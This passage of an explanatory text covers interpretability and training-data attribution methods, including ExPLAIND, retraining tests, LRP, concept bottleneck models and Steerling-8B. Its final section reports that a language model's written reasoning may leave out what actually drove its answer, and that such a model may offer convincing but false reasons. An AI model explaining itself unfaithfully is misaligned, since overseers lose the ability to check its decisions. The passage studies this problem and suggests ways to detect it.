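The full set of scores has one number for every combination of step, weight, training example and output. A run of 1,000 steps with a million weights, 10,000 examples and ten outputs would produce 100 trillion scores. Summing over examples or skipping steps makes the workload more manageable. With such shortcuts, the researchers studied 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, in about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one GPU. The feed-forward layers accounted for most of the improvement until around step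 60,000, after which the attention layers mattered more.

They did not have EuroLLM's original batches, so they sampled a new batch with a similar mix of languages and simulated one update at each checkpoint. The scores reproduced the resulting changes in loss to within a ten-thousandth of their average size. They were not tested on the updates that actually trained the model.

Exact accounting also doesn't establish causation. With the two copies in run A, every contribution adds up correctly, although removing one copy has no effect. *ExPLAIND* says that its framework is not designed to provide causal explanations. The framework's data scores predicted the effect of changing the training set about as well as TracIn's and slightly worse than those of TRAK, which combines gradients from several trained models, but none of the methods predicted it well.

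### A red square in the training images

A training photograph can influence a prediction because of the animal in it or because of something in the corner. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the responsible region. They first measure how closely the gradients of a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$ line up:

$$S(z,z')=\frac{\nabla\ell(\hat w,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\hat w,z')}{\|\nabla\ell(\hat w,z)\|\,\|\nabla\ell(\hat w,z')\|}.$$

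A score near 1 means that a training step on $z$ would also lower the loss on $z'$. Dividing by the lengths keeps outliers with large gradients from dominating. The method then computes how $S$ changes with each pixel of the training image and displays the result as a heatmap on that image.

To test it, Bacha and George added a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep training images, then fine-tuned an image network to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no squares, and the network often classified their sheep as cows. For one such mistake, a GradCAM map of the test image highlighted the sheep and did not reveal the problem. The training images that most influenced the prediction showed sheep with red squares, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

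GradCAM could hardly have revealed the square, because the image it explained did not contain it. An attribution for a training image might well have revealed it, as LRP maps revealed the source tag in photographs that contained it. Training feature attribution has an advantage here because it starts from the mistake and leads to the relevant training images, so nobody has to suspect them beforehand. In another case, the network mistook a sheep for a dog, and the most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together.

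Bacha and George also checked the heatmaps numerically on CIFAR-10. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of an influential image, filled in the rest with an average colour, took one training step on the result and measured the loss on the test image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% it could have been due to chance.

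The network had not trained on the images in this test, and each test used a single extra step. The result is therefore evidence of how training on an image would change the finished network, not of how images affected it during training. The formula has the same limitation because it uses only the final weights and the data. A run that started at $(0.5,0.5)$ with A's example would learn nothing, but a method limited to those inputs could not distinguish it from run A.

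Steerling-8B, a language model that Madsen and colleagues trained to be interpretable, can also trace its outputs to training data. These traces need the same kind of check before anyone treats that data as the cause of an output.

### Retraining as the test

The most direct check is to retrain without the supposedly responsible examples and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) did this for the concept of a snake. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise snakes from a middle layer's activations, and used TRAK on 20 image networks to find the training images that mattered most for this recognition.

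They then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images and retrained the networks. The probes recognised snakes as well as before, even without 10,000 images, about 8% of the training set. Konz and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the concept from many examples and that no small group is essential. Most images had similar scores, which fits this conclusion. However, each new probe was still trained on the original set of snake pictures. It might have learned to separate snakes from other things using only the network's general features for textures and shapes.

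For a cue such as the source tag, editing the training images is better than deleting them. Deleting tagged photographs also removes horses, so any change in the model's behaviour could come from having fewer horses to learn from. Erasing only the tag keeps the horses and isolates the cue. A control with random edits of the same size shows how much editing by itself affects the model.

The retrained networks will also differ by chance. On a dataset of spoken letters, Apicella and colleagues found that the accuracy of otherwise identical networks varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points when no source of randomness was fixed. Researchers can't detect an effect much smaller than that from one retrained network. Using ten random seeds for each of three conditions (original images, erased tags and control edits) takes 30 training runs, which is practical for a small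 classifier but not for a leading language model. For a leading language model, researchers can instead train smaller models, or continue training from a checkpoint, with and without the suspect data. Both are real interventions, but results from smaller models may not carry over to the large one, and continuing from a checkpoint tests only the data's effect from that point onward.

Retraining requires as much care with the starting weights as with the data. If someone retrained run B without its example but started from $(0,0)$, the output for $(1,0)$ would be 0, and they would wrongly attribute all of the original 0.5 to the example. To explain one particular model, the retraining has to start from that model's own starting weights and keep the rest of the run as close to the original as possible. Retraining should start from many different weights if the aim is to find out what behaviour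 a dataset tends to produce.

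## Explaining a decision while it is being made

Even a complete history of a model's training would not help a loan officer follow or correct a decision while the model is making it. Critics argue that LRP and LIME don't help either, because their explanations come after the output, list inputs without the steps in between, and need not reflect the model's computation.

### How LRP and LIME fare

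A bank can hold a loan decision for a minute, which is long enough to run either LRP or LIME on a small model, so it matters little that the explanation comes after the output. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and LRP can explain each token before the model generates the next. LIME is far too slow for this because it may need thousands of queries for each explanation.

LIME can't show intermediate steps at all, because it sees only the model's answers, whereas LRP can also score hidden neurons.

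LRP is more closely tied to the network's computation than LIME is, because it uses the network's own activations. But editing the explanation doesn't change the model's decision with either method.

### Steps inside one prediction

Because LRP reaches the inner layers, Tan and colleagues could use it to build graphs of single predictions. Each node is one token's list of numbers at one layer, and each link shows how much relevance passes between two nodes. Tracing every node separately would take a huge number of backward passes, so they processed many nodes in one batch and dropped those with very little relevance.

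In one failure, the small model Qwen3-0.6B had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of the brackets. The input heatmap showed strong evidence for both continuations, which didn't explain why the model wrote "First".

In the graph, the relevance of the brackets jumped from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16 and overtook that of "First". In later layers, "First" made three large contributions and the brackets only two, so "First" finished 5.25 logits ahead. The graph locates the failure much more precisely than the heatmap does, but it doesn't show what the later layers computed, and its numbers depend on LRP's rules. Blocking the contributions from "First" after layer 16 and running the model again would test this explanation directly.

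### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of explaining black-box models. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model, and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate model agrees with a bank's model on 90% of 1,000 loan applications, then for the other 100 it gives reasons for a decision the bank did not make. If the bank uses a short decision tree instead, the reasons are the steps that produced the decision, so an applicant who shows that one of them is false has shown that the decision was wrong.

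This argument is strongest against surrogates. LRP makes no predictions of its own that could differ from the model's. People have also used its maps to find real faults, such as the source tag on the horse photographs, which they then confirmed by editing the images. But finding a fault in a dataset is easier than justifying a decision to refuse one person, because a researcher can test a suspicion on hundreds of images before acting on it.

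Rudin rejects the objection that readable models have to be less accurate. Rudin's position is easier to believe for a table of incomes and debts than for raw text or photographs, which have few features that a short list of rules could use.

In the 2024 paper, Madsen and colleagues consider the practical obstacles more important. Lenders and insurers usually lack the staff to design their own interpretable models, so they must choose between a basic one, such as a decision tree, which the paper considers uncompetitive, and a ready-made neural network. Most research also aims only at predictive performance, so interpretable designs always lag behind. Supporters of interpretable models answer that it is short-sighted to follow the industry's convenience, and that legal duties to explain decisions may eventually force companies to switch.

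Existing models can partly meet the demand. In experiments described in the 2024 paper, researchers fine-tuned general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa on text with words removed. The models learned to handle missing words, so deleting a word became a fair test of its importance. This requires no new architecture, but it doesn't give the model readable steps.

A model designed to be interpretable may be only partly readable. Neural module networks answer a question by assembling a small program, for example one that finds some numbers, filters them and picks the largest. The program is easy to read, but each step is a neural network that may not do what its name suggests.

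### A layer of named concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and others introduced in 2020, include an intermediate step whose values people can understand. For the wolves and huskies, people would label each training photograph with the species and with concepts such as "snow", "long muzzle" and "blue eyes". One part of the network learns to score the concepts from the photograph, and another learns to predict the species from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum.

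Suppose a photograph of a husky gets 0.9 for snow, 0.2 for a long muzzle and 0.8 for blue eyes, and the model computes

$$\text{wolf score}=2\times0.9+1\times0.2-1.5\times0.8=0.8.$$

A positive score means "wolf". Anyone can see that snow added 1.8 to the score, decide that snow is irrelevant, and set its contribution to zero. The score becomes −1.0, and the output changes to "husky". This corrects the decision before it is final, by changing a step that the model uses to make it.

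The network that scores the concepts is as opaque as any other, so the model doesn't show why it gave blue eyes a score of 0.8. LRP could help explain that score. A concept's score can also contain information about other things in the picture, a problem called concept leakage. If the network learns to raise the muzzle score whenever there is snow in the picture, setting the snow score to zero removes only part of the snow's influence.

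### Steerling-8B

Language models need far more concepts than anyone could label by hand. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs presented in August 2026, is an attempt to build a concept layer at that scale. Madsen and colleagues trained it with labels for over 33,000 concepts. Language models tagged a sample of 44 million passages, a program grouped the tags into concepts, and a smaller network then learned to label the rest of the training text.

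The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output weights. It splits the transformer's final list of numbers at each position into named concepts, about three times as many unnamed ones that the model finds for itself, and a residual. The logit for a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\underbrace{\sum_i k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y}_{\text{named concepts}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_j\,U_j\cdot W_y}_{\text{unnamed concepts}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon\cdot W_y}_{\text{residual}}.$$

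Here $k_i$ is the activation of named concept $i$, $K_i$ is the list of numbers that represents that concept, and $W_y$ holds the output weights for $y$. For unnamed concepts, the corresponding terms are $u_j$ and $U_j$, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position.

To agreement and validity, their two conditions for a faithful attribution, Madsen and colleagues add three more for an inherently interpretable model.

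| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B approaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The scored quantities take part in computing the output | The concept layer feeds the output weights |
| Agreement | The scores predict the effect of an edit within a stated tolerance | Each concept adds a known amount to the logit |
| Validity | Training included edits of that kind | Training hid tokens and, later, amplified concepts |
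| Interpretation | A concept's name accurately describes what its variable encodes | Training compared concept scores with the labels |
| Coverage | The scored quantities explain a minimum share of the output, and the model reports the rest | Training discouraged reliance on the residual |

Most language models predict the next token, but Steerling-8B learned to fill in tokens that a special mask had replaced. Validity was the reason for this unusual design, since the mask gives the model a trained baseline for a missing word. A photo classifier, by contrast, was not trained to treat LIME's grey patches as missing parts of an image.

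The input scores come from Integrated Gradients, which moves each token's embedding gradually from the mask to the real token. Only the two ends of this path are states the model trained on, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path that way. An embedding halfway between the mask and "snow" does not match any token from training. Masking the word outright and running the model again avoids the problem.

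### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer holds about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6, roughly 10% below the 57.8 average of six open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6 on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaging 45.4.

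These comparisons mix the effect of the concept layer with differences in data and compute. For a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer on the same data. They report that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with compute, so the loss in performance should not grow with scale. The smallest models weaken this evidence, because the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model. This disadvantage shrinks as models grow, so performance appears to improve faster with scale than it otherwise would.

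Accuracy is a weaker objection to interpretable language models than it used to be, but building them still takes expertise and money that few banks have. The team labelled some 11 billion passages before pretraining, which alone took 320 GPUs about 21 days.

### What the concepts leave unexplained

The three parts add up exactly for any choice of concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Suppose the final list is $(3,2)$ and the output weights for "match" are $(2,1)$, so the logit is 8. If the concept "sports" supplies $(1,1)$ and an unnamed concept supplies $(1.5,0)$, the residual is $(0.5,1)$, and the contributions are 3, 3 and 2. If "sports" instead supplies an arbitrary $(0,2)$, the residual becomes $(1.5,0)$, and the contributions become 2, 3 and 3, which still add up to 8.

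An exact total is therefore no better evidence here than conservation is for LRP. The concepts matter only to the extent that training makes the model depend on them. To encourage that dependence, Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped parts of the residual during training and often replaced the model's concept scores with the labelled ones. They also tried removing the residual from a smaller model, but performance fell enough that they kept the residual.

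In the base model, concepts, including the unnamed ones, accounted for 88% of the total size of the logits (ignoring signs). In the first version of the example, concepts contribute 6 of the 8 units, but only 3 come from a named concept.

The names seem reasonably good. Nine people looked at the words most strongly associated with 100 concepts. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. But this study compared names with text, not with the model's internal variables. For the variables, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that concept promotes, and the base model averaged 3.77 out of 5.

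A good match doesn't rule out leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Its numerical contribution would be correct, and turning it down would have the predicted effect, but readers couldn't tell from its name that gender was part of the reason for the decision. For a loan or a job application, gender could be the part that matters most.

Correcting the model through its concepts is also harder than in the husky example. After pretraining, about a third of the tested concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. A short added phase of training on such pushes improved the results. A language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2, giving it 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Prompting an earlier version of the model for the concept had scored 0.91 and 1.59. Steering therefore expressed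 the concept more strongly but made the text worse, and the combined scores were almost equal.

Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every neuron. An ordinary transformer below the concept layer determines which concepts become active. The explanation can show that "sports" raised the logit for "match", but not how the "sports" concept became active.

### Using relevance between tokens

Allouche and Keshet use LRP itself to change an answer as the model writes it. Their method, from May 2026, targets hallucinations in models that combine text with images or sound, such as a caption that mentions a dog when the photograph contains none. (They call it LIME, for "Learning Inference-time Modality Enhancement", but it has nothing to do with Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME.)

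For every token of the answer, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model and takes the logit of the token it is about to write.
2. It uses AttnLRP to compute the relevance of every text token and every image or sound token.
3. It computes a loss that falls as the image or sound tokens gain a larger share of the relevance. A penalty keeps the next-token probabilities close to the original ones.
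4. It adjusts small additions to the attention layers' keys and values to lower this loss, usually seven times.
5. It writes the token and discards the additions.

The model's weights never change. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9% on questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. In longer descriptions, the share of sentences mentioning an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, although the descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present.

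A comparison suggests that the effect on accuracy depends on which tokens' relevance is changed. Raising the relevance of random tokens hardly changed accuracy, while raising that of image tokens improved it by 7.2 percentage points. Lowering the relevance of the region containing the object reduced accuracy by 3.4 points. The correct answer to every question in this comparison was "yes", so a general tendency to say yes would also have raised accuracy. However, accuracy also rose on the full benchmark, which includes questions about absent objects.

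The relevance scores alone would have been poor evidence of success, because the method optimises them directly. The share of relevance on the image rose from 10% to 17%, as intended. The share of the image's relevance inside the correct region also rose, from 27% to 35%, which is more informative because the program had no information about where that region was.

The main drawback is speed. With seven adjustments per token, LLaVA's output slowed from 3.02 tokens a second to 0.32, so a 100-token answer would take over five minutes instead of 33 seconds. MemVR, a rival method that doesn't use LRP, reached 86.9% on the same questions and slowed the model by only about 4%.

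This work addresses the complaint about timing, because the relevance scores influence each token before the model generates it. But only a program uses the scores, so the method doesn't make the decision any easier to understand.

### Long chains of reasoning

A single token's relevance scores explain little about an answer that took many steps. Suppose a model calculates the price of 17 boxes at $6 each plus $5 for delivery, and writes that the boxes cost $112 and the total is $117. A faithful relevance map for "117" would mark "112" and "5", and one for "112" would mark "17" and "6". Both maps mark the right numbers for their step, but neither shows that the multiplication is wrong (17 times 6 is 102).

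The number of scores also becomes unmanageable. If a model writes 2,000 tokens in reply to a 500-token prompt, and LRP explains each one in terms of all the text before it, the result is about three million scores. Adding up the scores each token receives gives one total per token but loses the order of the steps. Joining the explanations into a chain doesn't solve the problem either, because a different token early on could have led the model to write an entirely different continuation.

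Tan and colleagues ran into this limit when they found no usable token pair for most of the failures they collected. For errors that build up over several steps, they suggest explaining whole phrases or reasoning steps instead.

A more direct check is to edit a step and let the model continue. If someone changes "$112" to "$102" and the model then writes "$107", it used that step. If it still writes "$117", the total came from somewhere else.

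### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems to address all three complaints, because the text comes before the answer, sets out steps in order and becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next. A reader can also stop the model halfway and correct it.

But the model may not use the reasoning it writes, or may use something it leaves out. Madsen and colleagues point out in the Steerling-8B paper that ordinary training doesn't tie the written reasons to the computation behind the answer. The 2024 paper adds that models learn to explain themselves from examples written by people, who cannot see how the model works. Training therefore rewards explanations that people find convincing. A model that relied on the snow might write that it recognised the wolf by its ears and muzzle, because that is how a person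 would explain it.

The same weights produce a model's answer and its explanation, so the model could in principle report what influenced its answer. But in 2024, Madsen and colleagues found little evidence that models did this, and they knew of no method that made the models' explanations faithful.

Editing a written step can show that the answer depends on it, but not that the reasoning is complete. LRP can help find what is missing. If LRP assigns high relevance for the final answer to a prompt detail that the reasoning never mentions, such as an applicant's postcode, someone can change that detail and run the model again. If the decision changes and the written reasons still don't mention the postcode, they omit something that affected the outcome.
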